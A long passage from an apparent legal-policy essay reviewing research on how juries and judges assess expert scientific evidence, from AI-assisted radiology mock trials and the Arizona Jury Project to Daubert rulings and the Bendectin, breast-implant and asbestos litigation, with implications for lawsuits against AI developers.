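Mock-jury research on AI has concentrated on medicine, with the doctor who used the software as the defendant. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia and colleagues gave 2,000 American adults one of four stories. In each, an AI recommended either standard or unusual treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Doctors who accepted advice to give standard care reduced their risk of liability. Those who rejected unusual advice and gave standard care got no similar protection, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*. Participants seem to have counted the AI's agreement in the doctor's favour, so jurors might accept reliance on AI more readily than lawyers had feared.

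In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, 1,334 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and they blamed the radiologist more if an AI had spotted the problem. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) quotes the lead author's warning that missing something an AI has spotted could be worse for a radiologist than having had no AI. AZmed, which has an interest in selling such tools, reports in *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* that 72.9% of participants found against the radiologist when the AI had spotted the problem.

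*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a 2026 follow-up, reports on 282 participants who read about a hypothetical malpractice case. Nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had looked at the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked twice, although the mistake and the injury were identical. According to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the researchers did not investigate why. Jurors may take a second look as a sign of diligence, which would fit Bazelon's hope that lay people can judge a procedure when they cannot judge the science.

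These participants were judging the doctor and not the company that built the AI, but a developer could be in a similar position if one of its own safety tests had flagged a fault before release. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants in the 2025 study judged the radiologist less harshly when told the AI's error rates, a finding that might help such a developer. Their response is reasonable. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 scans show a bleed, and that an AI catches 45 of them but also flags 5% of the healthy scans. Roughly nine in ten of its 540 or so alarms will be false, so a radiologist who overrules one is usually right. A jury that hears only about the alarm that proved correct cannot know this, and a developer would need records of all the others to show it.

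## What recorded and interviewed juries did with expert evidence

To find out what jurors do with experts in real trials, researchers have to record juries or ask jurors afterwards what happened.

Researchers have rarely recorded juries. The Chicago Jury Project taped several civil juries, and the outcry led to laws against recording juries in federal courts and most state courts, as Diamond and Salerno recount. The main exception is the Arizona Jury Project, in which the psychologist and law professor Shari Diamond, with Neil Vidmar, Mary Rose and others, filmed fifty civil juries in Tucson.

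### How researchers got into the jury room

In 1995 Arizona began letting civil jurors discuss the evidence during breaks in the trial, which American judges had traditionally forbidden. Critics feared that jurors would make up their minds too early, and in 1998 the state's supreme court let Diamond, Vidmar and colleagues film juries to find out whether they did. The judge, the lawyers, both parties and the jurors had to consent, and neither side could obtain the tapes or use them in an appeal (*Juror Discussions During Civil Trials*, 2003). More than 95% of jurors agreed, but lawyers and litigants were warier, and the team got permission in only 22% of eligible trials.

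The researchers also filmed the testimony, so they could compare it with what jurors said about it. Jurors seldom mentioned the cameras, and on film they mocked a litigant's weight and accused a judge of balancing his chequebook. They were probably not on their best behaviour, although nobody can know how they would have talked unrecorded.

Of the fifty trials, 26 were about motor accidents, 17 about other injuries, four about medical malpractice and three about contracts. The median award was $25,500. The team left out trials expected to last more than twelve days, so the sample includes no cases like the antitrust suits that worried the Third Circuit. According to ABA Journal's *A Peek into the Jury Room*, the researchers had to promise that nobody else would ever see the tapes. Other scholars therefore cannot check how the team interpreted them.

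### What jurors asked the experts

Arizona jurors can also submit written questions for witnesses, which the judge reads out if the rules of evidence allow. *Juror Questions During Trial* (Diamond, Rose and colleagues, 2006) treats the 829 questions from the fifty trials as a record of what jurors were thinking before anyone had argued with them. Experts testified in person in 43 of the trials, and both sides called experts in 24. The 122 experts were mostly doctors, engineers and other professionals of the kind injury cases need.

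Jurors questioned just under half of these experts. Only 15 of their 257 questions to experts were about credentials or experience. Jurors mostly asked what the expert meant or how the expert knew it. One juror asked an engineer how he could be sure that a man had hit his shoulder without knowing the man's weight or sitting position. Another asked what else could have caused an injury, and why the expert thought those causes less plausible.

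These jurors were examining the content of the testimony, which Brewer thought most jurors could not usefully do. But experts usually describe their careers before anything else, so a juror who relied on credentials had little reason to ask about them. It is also unclear why some experts got no questions, since jurors may have understood them, thought them unimportant or simply believed them.

About 42% of all the questions were attempts to check one source against another, which Diamond and colleagues call cross-checking. Jurors did this in several ways:

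- They asked for objective measurements. They trusted X-rays and MRI scans more than tests that depend on what a patient reports.
- They asked about outside standards, such as safety codes and professional rules.
- They compared the claim with what normally happens. One juror asked an expert how the accident compared with backing into a light pole in a car park.

Jurors in an AI case could use the first method by asking for a chatbot's logs or a developer's test results. The second would help less because frontier developers have few settled customs. The third depends on experience, and hardly any jurors have trained a language model, whereas most have driven a car and have some idea of what a collision does. Their experience of using chatbots might mislead them about how the models work.

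### How jurors argued about the testimony

Among the juries allowed to talk during the trial, 25 had a break after an expert testified. Jurors mentioned at least one expert before deliberations in 80% of these cases.

In one trial, jurors disagreed about a defendant who said she had considered something that her records did not mention. One juror thought she might be telling the truth. Another cited the opposing expert on the importance of documentation and insisted that anything not written down had never been done or even thought. Others tested that standard against their own idea of how people work, answering that people in medical work often think things without recording them.

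In a malpractice trial, an expert testified that the doctor should have prescribed a particular drug. A juror asked how long the drug would take to work, and later told the others that the expert had said it would take almost no time. Another juror pointed out that they still didn't know whether it would have worked for this patient.

Common sense can also mislead jurors. The American Bar Foundation's *How Civil Juries Really Decide Cases* (2007), a report on a seminar at which Diamond presented the project, describes a plaintiff who said she might need to get up and walk around during the trial. The jurors noticed that she never did, and one said she herself had moved more than the plaintiff. They may have caught an exaggeration, or the plaintiff may have sat through the pain because she was in court.

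The jurors knew that lawyers hire experts. When one juror said an expert was independent and had nothing to gain, another replied, "Nothing but $750 for testifying." Another jury wondered whether a lawyer and the chiropractors in the case were "buddies". *Beyond Fantasy and Nightmare* (Diamond, 2006) cites a survey in which 30% of jurors said experts had given biased testimony.

It is much harder to say how often this suspicion affected a verdict. Of the 829 questions, 137 were about a witness's motives or character, but almost two-thirds of those were for the plaintiffs and defendants. Only a few jurors asked whether a witness was being paid. Jurors in a real trial know far more about the case than the mock jurors who distrusted "hired guns" did, and if both sides have paid their experts, the fees don't help jurors choose between them.

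### Which mistakes other jurors caught

Discussion among jurors could spread errors as well as correct them. To see which happened, Diamond and colleagues examined five long trials with difficult or contradictory testimony. They identified the times during breaks when a juror asked what had been said in court, or when jurors disagreed about it, and checked the jury's answer against the trial record.

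| Trial | Exchanges about what was said | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer, or one that could not be checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95 | 89 | 0 | 6 |
| Second | 44 | 38 | 1 | 5 |
| Third | 25 | 16 | 0 | 9 |
| Fourth | 50 | 47 | 0 | 3 |
| Fifth | 30 | 28 | 0 | 2 |

Two of the right answers in the third trial were slightly incomplete. The one wrong answer was about a minor point.

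In the first trial, the judge had told the jurors to disregard part of an expert's testimony, and one of them could not remember which part. Several experts had testified in a row, so the jurors went through their notes and established that the judge had meant the opinion of the silver-haired man, the first defence witness, on what caused a knee fracture. They also understood the reason for the ruling, which one juror explained by saying that the witness "couldn't back it up".

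This is good evidence that jurors help each other remember testimony, but weaker evidence about whether they judge it well. A jury can accurately remember testimony that was wrong, and the researchers could count only the confusions that someone mentioned aloud. Also, about 64% of all such exchanges in the five trials were about what to infer from undisputed facts, and the trial record has no right answer for those.

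Hans and Saks (2018), in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, distinguish understanding expert evidence from resolving conflicts between experts and from applying the evidence to the wider dispute. The check against the trial record tests only part of that understanding.

Jurors were less successful with the law. Diamond and Salerno report that, in the recorded deliberations, jurors explicitly dealt with only about half of their questions and legal misstatements. But Diamond, Murphy and Rose (2012), in *The "Kettleful of Law" in Real Jury Deliberations*, reject the common belief that jurors either ignore the judge's instructions or are hopelessly confused by them. In a negligence case against an AI developer, an uncorrected mistake about what "reasonable care" means could matter as much as a mistake about the technology.

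### Leaders and experts on the jury

Forepersons don't seem to have imposed their views on their juries. In the fifty trials, they spoke about twice as much as the average juror, but in 29 trials someone else spoke more, and other jurors were the first to propose about 70% of the outcomes that juries eventually adopted. When asked afterwards how they would have decided alone, 62% of forepersons and 59% of other jurors agreed with the jury's verdict, according to the American Bar Foundation. About four in ten jurors would therefore have decided differently, so many verdicts must have involved some compromise.

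A juror with relevant training could have a different kind of influence. In the questionnaires, 13% of jurors said something in their work was relevant to the case, and another 10% had relevant jobs but did not say so. They included nurses in malpractice cases and engineers in car-accident cases. Such jurors can explain testimony that the others have missed. Diamond warned that they can also give what amounts to expert evidence that no judge has screened and no lawyer can cross-examine. The recordings were fairly reassuring, because jurors who claimed expertise from their work were much less likely to offer information that favoured only one side.

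In an AI case, a juror who had built websites could sound authoritative about training a frontier model, and the other jurors might not recognize the lack of expertise.

### What jurors said in interviews

Interviews can cover trials that nobody was allowed to film, including very long ones, but they depend on jurors' memory and honesty. The Arizona tapes offer a rough check on both. Of the jurors told not to discuss the case before deliberating, 31% admitted having done so in the jury room. The cameras recorded someone mentioning the case in nine of the 13 juries given that instruction, and repeated discussions in six. Diamond and colleagues concluded that these jurors had under-reported their discussions. Jurors might similarly say they weighed the science when they had trusted the more likeable witness.

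Sanja Kutnjak Ivković and Valerie Hans interviewed 55 jurors from seven civil trials for *Jurors' Evaluations of Expert Testimony* (2003). They found that jurors judged both the expert as a person and what the expert said. Jurors in the Arizona recordings likewise discussed experts' fees and the reasoning behind their opinions, sometimes in the same conversation.

Studies of complex trials are less encouraging. Joseph Sanders (1993) studied the jury in *Havner v. Merrell Dow*, one of many suits over Bendectin, the anti-nausea drug in *Daubert*. Molly Selvin and Larry Picus (1987) studied an asbestos trial. Diamond and Salerno cite both studies as evidence that expert testimony sometimes confuses jurors. An American Bar Association study of complex cases (1989) found that jurors' understanding was uneven. But Richard Lempert, who reviewed the evidence on complex trials in 1993, thought jurors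 generally used reasonable strategies to evaluate experts.

A juror who cannot follow the epidemiology can still notice that an expert avoided a question, or ask a better-informed juror to explain. Diamond reports that juries draw on their most competent member to assess expert evidence. This is sensible if the other jurors can tell who that is, but it doesn't guarantee the right answer.

### Comparing real juries with experiments

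In both kinds of research, jurors paid attention to what experts said. Salerno's mock juries mostly discussed the content of the testimony, and the Arizona jurors' questions also focused mainly on it.

Researchers agree less about testimony that jurors cannot follow. Cooper and colleagues thought their mock jurors relied on credentials when they did not understand the testimony. Diamond argues that jurors are more likely to reject testimony they cannot understand, and that credentials and jargon help an expert only if jurors understand the main point. The mock jurors in the PCB case may have understood the expert's conclusion and missed only the medical terms. If Diamond is right, an injured user whose expert explains an AI model badly may lose even if the expert is eminent.

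The Arizona researchers found from the recordings that jurors thought hard about experts and remembered testimony accurately. Jurors can do both and still miss a confounded study, so the finding is compatible with the Association for Psychological Science article, which concludes that judges, lawyers and juries are all poor at evaluating the quality of expert evidence. The researchers could not plant flaws in the evidence, as the experimenters did, to see whether jurors noticed. Real juries look better than mock juries at keeping track of evidence, since they have notes, exhibits and more time.

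Arizona's jurors also had unusual help, since all fifty juries could submit questions and 37 could discuss the evidence during the trial. A national survey of recent jury trials, cited by Diamond and colleagues, found that jurors could ask questions in only 15% of state trials and 11% of federal ones. A federal jury in an AI case might therefore have more trouble with expert evidence than the recorded juries did.

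Neither method has measured how often real juries reach the right answer in a scientific dispute. The recorded trials seldom had an independently known answer, and mock trials with a known answer are much shorter and simpler than real ones. The recordings also include few very difficult cases. Judges rated how easy the expert testimony was to understand, from 1 (extremely difficult) to 7 (extremely easy). The average was 5.14 in most of the trials but 2.75 in the eight longest or most medically complex ones. A dispute over the safety of a frontier model would probably be closer to those eight.

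## How well judges handle science and economics

Judges also have to evaluate expert testimony, both when they decide which experts a jury may hear and when they weigh competing experts in an injunction suit. Researchers have tested judges' scientific knowledge, counted the experts they exclude and tracked their rulings on appeal.

### What judges know about scientific method

Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the gatekeepers*, surveyed a random national sample of 400 state judges by telephone about the *Daubert* factors. Judges had most trouble with falsifiability, which means that some possible observation could prove a theory wrong, and error rate, which is how often a method gives the wrong answer. Only about one judge in twenty could explain either idea clearly.

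A telephone interview is a harsh test of a judge's understanding, because in court lawyers explain such ideas in written arguments and the judge may have weeks to think about them. Some of the judges worked in states that had kept the older *Frye* test, so they may never have needed the *Daubert* factors. Still, a judge who doesn't clearly understand error rates could easily accept an expert's statement that an AI safety test is "99% accurate" without asking whether its mistakes are false alarms or missed dangers.

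In *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations* (2000), Kovera and McAuliff tested whether judges could recognise a weak study. They gave judges descriptions of an expert's psychological research, varying whether the study was sound or flawed and whether a peer-reviewed journal had published it. Seventeen percent of the judges said they would admit the evidence, and neither the study's quality nor its publication affected their decisions.

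The judges were therefore strict but did not distinguish well between sound and flawed research. Most would have excluded the expert's testimony even when the research was sound, which could end a justified claim. Some of this strictness may come from distrust of psychology, and judges might treat chemistry or computer science differently. Judges with scientific training rated the sound study more highly than untrained judges did, while untrained judges were more favourable to a study with a confound. However, Kovera and McAuliff did not assign the training, so trained judges may have differed from the others in other ways.

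Jurors are unlikely to correct a judge's mistake in admitting a bad study, because they tend to assume the judge has checked it. Schweitzer and Saks found in *The Gatekeeper Effect* that telling mock jurors a judge had checked a study did not change their ratings.

### Whether *Daubert* changed what judges admit

Federal judges became stricter after *Daubert*. The Federal Judicial Center asked them in 1991 and 1998 about their most recent civil trial with expert testimony. The share who said they had admitted all the testimony offered without limits fell from 75% to 59%.

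Dixon and Gill (2002), in *Changes in the Standards for Admitting Expert Evidence in Federal Civil Cases*, examined a sample of federal trial judges' opinions from 1980 to 1999. After *Daubert*, judges were more likely to assess whether an expert's evidence was reliable, and for a few years they found a larger share of it unreliable. That share then fell, perhaps because lawyers learned to prepare their experts better and leave out the weakest ones, or because judges became less strict. Judges also continued to rely more on general acceptance among scientists than on newer factors such as falsifiability, possibly because few of them could explain that concept.

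Dixon and Gill could study only written opinions, and judges decide many disputes over experts briefly or aloud. The study's counts also cannot show whether judges excluded the right experts. A rise in exclusions could mean that judges were catching more bad science, or that they were rejecting more testimony regardless of its quality, as most judges in Kovera and McAuliff's study did.

The wording of the legal test may matter less than lawyers assume. In *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?* (2005), Edward Cheng and Albert Yoon examined where defendants preferred to fight injury cases. A defendant sued in state court can often move the case to federal court, where *Daubert* applies, if the parties come from different states. If defendants thought *Daubert* was stricter, they should have moved cases out of *Frye* states more often than out of *Daubert* states. Cheng and Yoon found no sign of this.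 They suggested that *Daubert* had made judges everywhere more alert to bad science, whichever test they applied. If so, someone suing an AI developer would gain little by choosing a state such as New York just because it uses *Frye*.

### Excluding experts under the 2023 rule

The December 2023 amendment to Rule 702 was meant to stop judges from leaving doubts about the basis for an expert's opinion to the jury. The Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from California, had a reputation for being lenient about expert testimony. Vince Chhabria, the trial judge in charge of thousands of federal claims that the weedkiller Roundup causes cancer, once called the circuit "more tolerant of shaky expert opinions than other circuits", according to Faegre Drinker's *Clearing the Weeds*.

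One of those claims led to the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Engilis v. Monsanto Company* (2025). Peter Engilis sprayed Roundup at his Florida homes several times a month from 1990 and developed a blood cancer. His only evidence that Roundup caused it was the opinion of Andrew Schneider, an oncologist with 34 years' experience. Schneider used a standard method called differential etiology, in which a doctor lists the possible causes of an illness and rules some out to find the most likely one. He ruled out obesity because a fact sheet of unclear origin described Engilis as "negative" for it.

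At a hearing, Monsanto's lawyer produced medical records that put Engilis's body mass index at about 33 in both 2000 and 2014, above the obesity threshold of 30. Schneider answered that the distribution of fat matters more than the index, but he had never spoken to Engilis or seen a photograph of him, and he conceded that he could not say whether Engilis was obese. He then argued that obesity does not cause this cancer. He cited his own patients, fat and thin, and an article he had found on Google the night before, which he said showed a link in only three of forty studies. His written report contained none of this. Chhabria excluded his opinion, and Engilis lost without a trial.

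The Ninth Circuit upheld both rulings. Some of its earlier decisions had said that judges should apply Rule 702 with a "liberal thrust" favouring admission, but the court now said that there is no presumption in favour of admission. Although Chhabria had ruled two weeks before the new version of the rule took effect, the court added that Engilis would have lost under either version.

Chhabria did not need to know oncology to find these faults. He only had to compare what the expert claimed with what the expert had actually done, as lawyers do all the time. The case shows that a generalist judge can catch careless reasoning, but it is weak evidence of how one would choose between two careful scientists. It also leaves open what caused the cancer. If obesity has no link to the disease, Schneider's conclusion may have been right even though his reasons were poor.

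An expert who blames a chatbot for a user's psychosis could expect similar questions about drugs, sleep and family history. The Ninth Circuit does not require experts to rule out every other cause, but they must give sound reasons for the ones they rule out. The court could therefore be less likely to exclude a psychiatrist who admitted that family history might have contributed than one who dismissed it without checking. The court also lets experts rely more on a doctor's experience when a disease is rare and there is little published research, which might help plaintiffs with new kinds of injuries, such as those from chatbots.

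Other judges have applied *Engilis* to ordinary product claims. In the Ninth Circuit's *Jensen v. Camco Manufacturing LLC*, a man blamed an injury on a product called the Campfire, and his case also ended before trial after the judge excluded his causation expert. But courts have adopted the new wording unevenly. In *Ninth Circuit Gets On Board With The Rule 702 Amendments*, a post on a blog for lawyers who defend drug companies, Baird (2025) complains that the Sixth Circuit had recently upheld the exclusion of an expert without considering the amendments.

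### Patent appeals and the trouble with counting reversals

If judges often misunderstand technical evidence, their mistakes might show up on appeal. Patent cases look like a good place to check, because they involve technology and a single specialised court, the Federal Circuit, has heard the appeals since 1982. For *Judges, Juries, and Patent Cases* (2000), Kimberly Moore studied every patent case that reached trial from 1983 to 1999. She found that the Federal Circuit upheld juries' decisions about as often as judges'.

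Moore warned against concluding that judges and juries were equally accurate. The Federal Circuit asks only whether substantial evidence supported a jury's finding of fact, and it defers to judges' findings too, so appeals will leave many mistakes uncorrected. Juries also give no reasons, so an appeal judge may see no sign that a jury was confused.

The Federal Circuit reversed far more often when it did not defer. In a later article, Moore (2001) found that trial judges had misinterpreted the wording of patents in about a third of the cases appealed. At the time, the Federal Circuit decided the meaning of a patent afresh, as a question of law. Its higher reversal rate on this question than on facts therefore does not show that trial judges are worse at reading patents than juries are at judging technology.

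Suppose trial judges misread the patent in 30 of 100 appealed cases, and juries get the facts wrong in 30 of another 100. If appeal judges decide the meaning of each patent afresh and are right 80% of the time, they will reverse 24 of the 30 wrong readings and 14 of the 70 correct ones, or 38 in all. If they overturn juries only for obvious mistakes, they might reverse 10. Trial judges would then look almost four times as unreliable as juries, although both made the same number of mistakes. More than a third of the reversals of trial judges would also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

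Rulings on whether to admit an expert are even harder to assess by their outcomes on appeal. Appeal courts overturn them only for abuse of discretion, so they could uphold both a judge who excluded an expert and another who admitted the same expert on similar facts.

Moore found better evidence of a weakness in juries by comparing two kinds of lawsuit. Usually the patent owner sues for infringement, but sometimes the company accused of copying sues first, asking the court to declare that it has done nothing wrong. Patent owners won 68% of jury trials in suits they had started and 38% in suits the other side had started. If the gap arose because companies sued first only when they had strong cases, it should also have appeared in trials before judges, but there owners' success hardly depended on who had sued. Moore took this as a sign that irrelevant details influence jurors, who may see whoever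 brings the complaint as the injured party. However, as in other comparisons of bench and jury trials, the judges and juries may have heard different kinds of cases.

Judges do not have much more practice with patents than jurors do. When Moore wrote, the federal courts held about 100 patent trials a year and had more than 800 active and senior trial judges, so an average judge would preside over one every eight years. She asked 47 heads of corporate patent departments to rate, from 1 to 10, their confidence that judges and juries could understand the technology. They gave judges 5.6 and juries 3.7. Their companies were often defendants, which may have affected their view of juries, but they had less reason to rate judges low.

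Lemley, Li and Urban (2013), in *Does Familiarity Breed Contempt Among Judges Deciding Patent Cases?*, found that the more patent cases a trial judge had handled, the less likely the judge was to rule for the patent owner on infringement. Experience had no relationship to rulings on whether the patent was valid. Experienced judges may be better at recognizing weak infringement claims, but they may also have grown tired of patent owners or attracted different cases. The win rates are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because nobody knows how many of those owners deserved to win.

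### Economic evidence in antitrust cases

Antitrust judges often have to assess competing statistical models of how a merger or pricing practice will affect consumers. Richard Posner, a judge and leading scholar of law and economics, thought it "unrealistic to expect the average judge or juror" to understand every criticism of an econometric study. In an American Bar Association survey of 42 antitrust economists, only 24% said judges usually understood the economics of a case, although some of the economists had presumably testified for the losing side, which may have biased their answers.

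Baye and Wright (2011), in *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?*, tried to measure how well judges handle economics, using 714 antitrust decisions from 1996 to 2006. They classed a decision as complex if it contained any of 14 terms, such as "regression", "econometrics" or "expert report", and as simple otherwise. They also recorded which judges had already taken basic economics courses run by the Law and Economics Center at George Mason University.

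| | Decisions | Share appealed | Share of appealed decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex cases | 222 | 50.5% | 27.7% |
| Simple cases | 492 | 26.2% | 18.6% |
| Judges with economic training | 97 | 22.7% | 13.6% |
| Judges without it | 617 | 35.5% | 23.7% |

Baye and Wright mainly used appeals as their sign of error. They argued that the parties have their own economists and can tell when a judge has misunderstood the evidence, and that a losing party will pay for an appeal only if it sees a good chance of proving a mistake. After adjusting for the type of case, the type of plaintiff and the region, they found that parties appealed complex decisions about 10 percentage points more often than simple ones. In simple cases, parties appealed trained judges' decisions about 10 percentage points less often than untrained judges' decisions. In complex cases, training made no detectable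 difference. The number of antitrust opinions a judge had already written also made no detectable difference, which counts against the idea that judges will learn economics just by hearing more of these cases.

The table's 13-point gap in appeal rates between trained and untrained judges is mostly misleading. Administrative law judges at the Federal Trade Commission, whose rulings go on appeal to the commissioners, made 73 of the decisions. None of these judges had taken the course, and parties appealed 92% of their decisions. Without these decisions, the appeal rate for untrained judges falls from 35.5% to about 28%, only five points above the rate for trained judges, a difference that could easily be chance. When Baye and Wright analysed federal trial judges separately, training reduced appeals in simple cases by 9.5 points, which falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.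 The reversal rates are even weaker evidence, because parties appealed only 22 of the trained judges' decisions and the 13.6% rate represents three reversals.

The finding that parties appeal complex rulings more often is stronger, but it has more than one explanation. Parties hire economists when a lot of money is at stake, and they appeal for the same reason. Baye and Wright acknowledge that their measure of complexity may partly capture the size of the dispute. Complex cases may also be closer, which would give the loser more reason to appeal even if the judge understood the case just as well. The finding is therefore weak support for the Third Circuit's fear that some cases are too complicated for a jury, and it cannot show whether a jury would have done better or worse than these judges.

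### Whether training made judges more accurate

Critics of the George Mason courses said that they moved judges towards free-market opinions, while defenders said that they taught judges to get economics right. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) studied the main course, which the law professor Henry Manne started in 1976. It lasted two weeks at a beachside hotel, with expenses paid, and much of the money came from businesses and conservative foundations. The teachers included the free-market economist Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, who was not part of that movement. Judges of both parties praised the course, and Ruth Bader Ginsburg thanked the organisers for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses". By 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended.

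For years the course had more applicants than places. The organisers admitted judges in the order they applied, so the year a judge attended depended partly on luck. Ash and colleagues used this to compare each judge's rulings before and after the course with those of other judges on the same court who attended in different years. Courts generally assign cases to judges at random, so a change in a judge's rulings is unlikely to come from a change in the cases.

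After the course, appeal judges used more of the language of economics in their opinions and voted against federal labour and environmental agencies 16 to 17 percentage points more often. Trial judges sent convicted defendants to prison about six percentage points more often. The increase was about eight points for crimes unrelated to drugs and smaller for drug crimes, where it could have been due to chance. Judges may have picked up some of Friedman's opinions, such as his support for legalising drugs, along with his economics, although the course spent little time on criminal law.

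The evidence on agencies has some weaknesses. In several versions of the analysis, judges' votes were already shifting in the three years before they attended the course, so some may have signed up while their views were changing. The result also disappears when judges with more cases are given more weight, instead of each judge counting equally in each year. The design can detect only short-run effects, because the judges in the comparison group eventually took the course too.

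Ash and colleagues found few signs, besides a change in who won, that the course made judges more accurate. Judges used no more statistical language afterwards, and if anything used less, although Ginsburg was grateful for the lessons on regression. Later judges did not cite their opinions more often, which they might have done if the opinions had become more useful. In antitrust, where economics matters most, the published estimates are mostly too imprecise to show any effect. In an earlier version of the paper, Ash and colleagues reported that trained judges favoured laxer antitrust enforcement, but in the later version they describe the result as mixed, and it rests on only about 100 cases.

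This also weakens the argument from appeals. By the late 1990s, about half of federal appeals were heard by a panel with at least one judge who had taken Manne's course. A litigant who lost before a trained judge would often have faced a like-minded panel, and so might not have appealed. Baye and Wright found that judges' political party did not explain the lower appeal rate. But the course changed judges of both parties, so checking for party would not detect a shared outlook they had learned on the course.

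A shift in one direction could still be an improvement. If judges had been upholding regulations without noticing what they cost, learning to count the costs would make them rule against agencies more often and more accurately. Whether that happened depends on how good the regulations were, which Ash and colleagues leave readers to judge. The longer prison sentences are harder to describe as a correction. Economics can support longer sentences because they deter crime or shorter ones because prison is expensive, and how severely to punish is partly a moral question.

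Training has a better record on questions with an agreed answer. Ash and colleagues cite a study in which utility regulators took a finance course and then set prices closer to what standard financial theory recommends. In Kovera and McAuliff's study, judges with scientific training likewise gave the sound research higher ratings. A course can apparently teach a method, but the Manne course mainly taught a general way of thinking about policy, and its clearest effect was on which side judges favoured.

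Researchers could separate a course's effect on judges' accuracy from its effect on their leanings by assigning places at random and then asking all the applicants to rule on the same case files. Some files would contain an economic error that helped the company, and others an error that helped the government. Judges who had become more accurate would catch more errors of both kinds, while judges who had only changed their leanings would catch more of the errors that helped the side they had come to distrust.

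A course that taught judges about AI could influence their rulings without teaching anything false, by spending more time on some risks and benefits than on others. Developers could fund such a course, as could groups that want to halt development, and either could hire respected scientists to teach it. Opposition to the George Mason courses led to a proposed law that would effectively have banned private funding of judges' training, but a publicly funded course would also have to choose what to teach.

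## Trials on disputed science compared with what scientists concluded

Appeals are a poor guide to whether a court got the science right, and later research is a better one where it exists. Courts have ruled on whether a drug, an implant or a weedkiller made people ill, sometimes years before the main studies appeared, and scientists have since settled some of those questions. These lawsuits are not a random sample, because scholars and journalists write about the ones that went badly or were very expensive, so they are better evidence of how courts make mistakes than of how often.

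### Bendectin

Tens of millions of pregnant women took Bendectin, the anti-nausea drug in *Daubert*, after it went on sale in 1956. About 3% of babies have a major birth defect, so 30 million users would have had about 900,000 affected children even if the drug were harmless. Many parents suspected the drug, and they began suing in 1977.

Juries disagreed about whether Bendectin causes birth defects. In 1985 Carl Rubin, a federal judge in Cincinnati, combined more than 800 suits and asked a jury to decide only that question. He kept visibly disabled children out of the courtroom. The jurors found for the manufacturer, Merrell Dow. Juries that heard one family's whole story sometimes found against the company. A Washington jury awarded $95 million in 1987, and the Texas jury in *Havner*, a case Joseph Sanders studied, awarded more than $33 million in 1991.

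Judges eventually overturned every award. The families' experts relied on animal tests, the drug's chemical structure and reanalyses of other people's data. By the time of *Daubert*, scientists had published more than 30 studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused birth defects in humans. In 1994 Paul McKeigue and colleagues pooled the research and estimated that the rate of birth defects among babies exposed to the drug was 0.95 times the rate among other babies, with a plausible range from 0.88 to 1.04.

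If exposure multiplies a risk by *R*, the relative risk, then (*R* − 1)/*R* of the cases among exposed people would not have happened without it. That share exceeds one half, and so meets the civil standard of "more likely than not", only when *R* is above 2. This is why the Ninth Circuit, when it finally rejected the *Daubert* families' case in 1995, looked for evidence that Bendectin more than doubled the risk. At 1.04, the top of McKeigue's range, the drug would account for about one defect in 26. The formula misses people whom an exposure made ill sooner than they would have been, and an average can hide a vulnerable minority, but no plausible adjustment would raise one in 26 above one half.

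Mary Oxendine's $750,000 verdict from 1983 stood until 1996, when a judge in Washington, D.C., set it aside because of research published after the trial. Merrell Dow had withdrawn the drug, Bendectin, in 1983, citing the cost of insurance and litigation, although it was winning most of its cases. Appeal judges could cancel awards, but they could not return the drug to the market. Jeffrey Kutcher and colleagues reported in 2003 that American birth defect rates did not fall after the withdrawal, while hospital admissions for nausea in pregnancy doubled. In 2013 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the same combination of ingredients under a new name, Diclegis.

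### Silicone breast implants

In December 1991 a San Francisco jury awarded $7.3 million to Mariann Hopkins, who blamed breast implants made by Dow Corning for her connective tissue disease. Nobody had yet published a large study comparing women with and without implants, but the jurors saw company documents suggesting that Dow Corning had known of leaks and tested its product poorly. A few months later the FDA restricted implants because manufacturers had not shown they were safe, and many people took this to mean the implants were dangerous. A Houston jury then awarded another woman $25 million, and in 1994 the manufacturers offered a national settlement worth $4.25 billion.

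Epidemiological results began to appear that June. Sherine Gabriel and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic found that 749 women with implants had about the same rate of connective tissue disease as women without them, a relative risk of 1.06. But these diseases are rare, and the study was too small to rule out that implants almost tripled the risk. Larger studies narrowed the range. The result least favourable to manufacturers was a relative risk of 1.24, from a 1996 survey of about 395,000 female health professionals by Charles Hennekens and colleagues. The survey relied on women's own reports of their illnesses. Even if that figure is right, implants caused only about a fifth of the disease among women who had them.

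Meanwhile the settlement collapsed. About 400,000 women had registered, far more than the money could cover, and Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy in 1995. Many of its claimants waited until 2004 to be paid.

Sam Pointer, the Alabama judge in charge of the federal suits, had appointed four scientists to review the evidence. They reported in 1998 that the evidence did not link silicone breast implants to systemic disease. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government on health, reached the same conclusion. It also found that ruptures, infections and hardened tissue were common and often led to more surgery. The FDA let the implants back on general sale in 2006.

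Jurors were therefore probably wrong about the disease and right that the companies had tested too little. The science on implant safety was also not quite settled. In 2011 the FDA warned of a possible link between implants and a rare lymphoma, a different illness from the one women had sued over in the early 1990s, and in 2019 Allergan recalled its textured models worldwide.

### Asbestos and PFOA

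In lawsuits over asbestos, courts correctly found that it was dangerous. Clarence Borel, who had installed insulation in Texas since 1936, sued its manufacturers in 1969. He died before a jury awarded about $79,000, and in 1973 the Fifth Circuit upheld the verdict in *Borel v. Fibreboard*. The judges held that a manufacturer must know what an expert in its field would know, and must warn the people who use its product.

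The jurors had much better science than the Bendectin juries did. Irving Selikoff and colleagues had reported in 1964 that 45 of 632 insulation workers had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, when about 6.6 such deaths would have been normal. That is a relative risk of 6.8, which by the simple formula means asbestos caused about 85% of those deaths.

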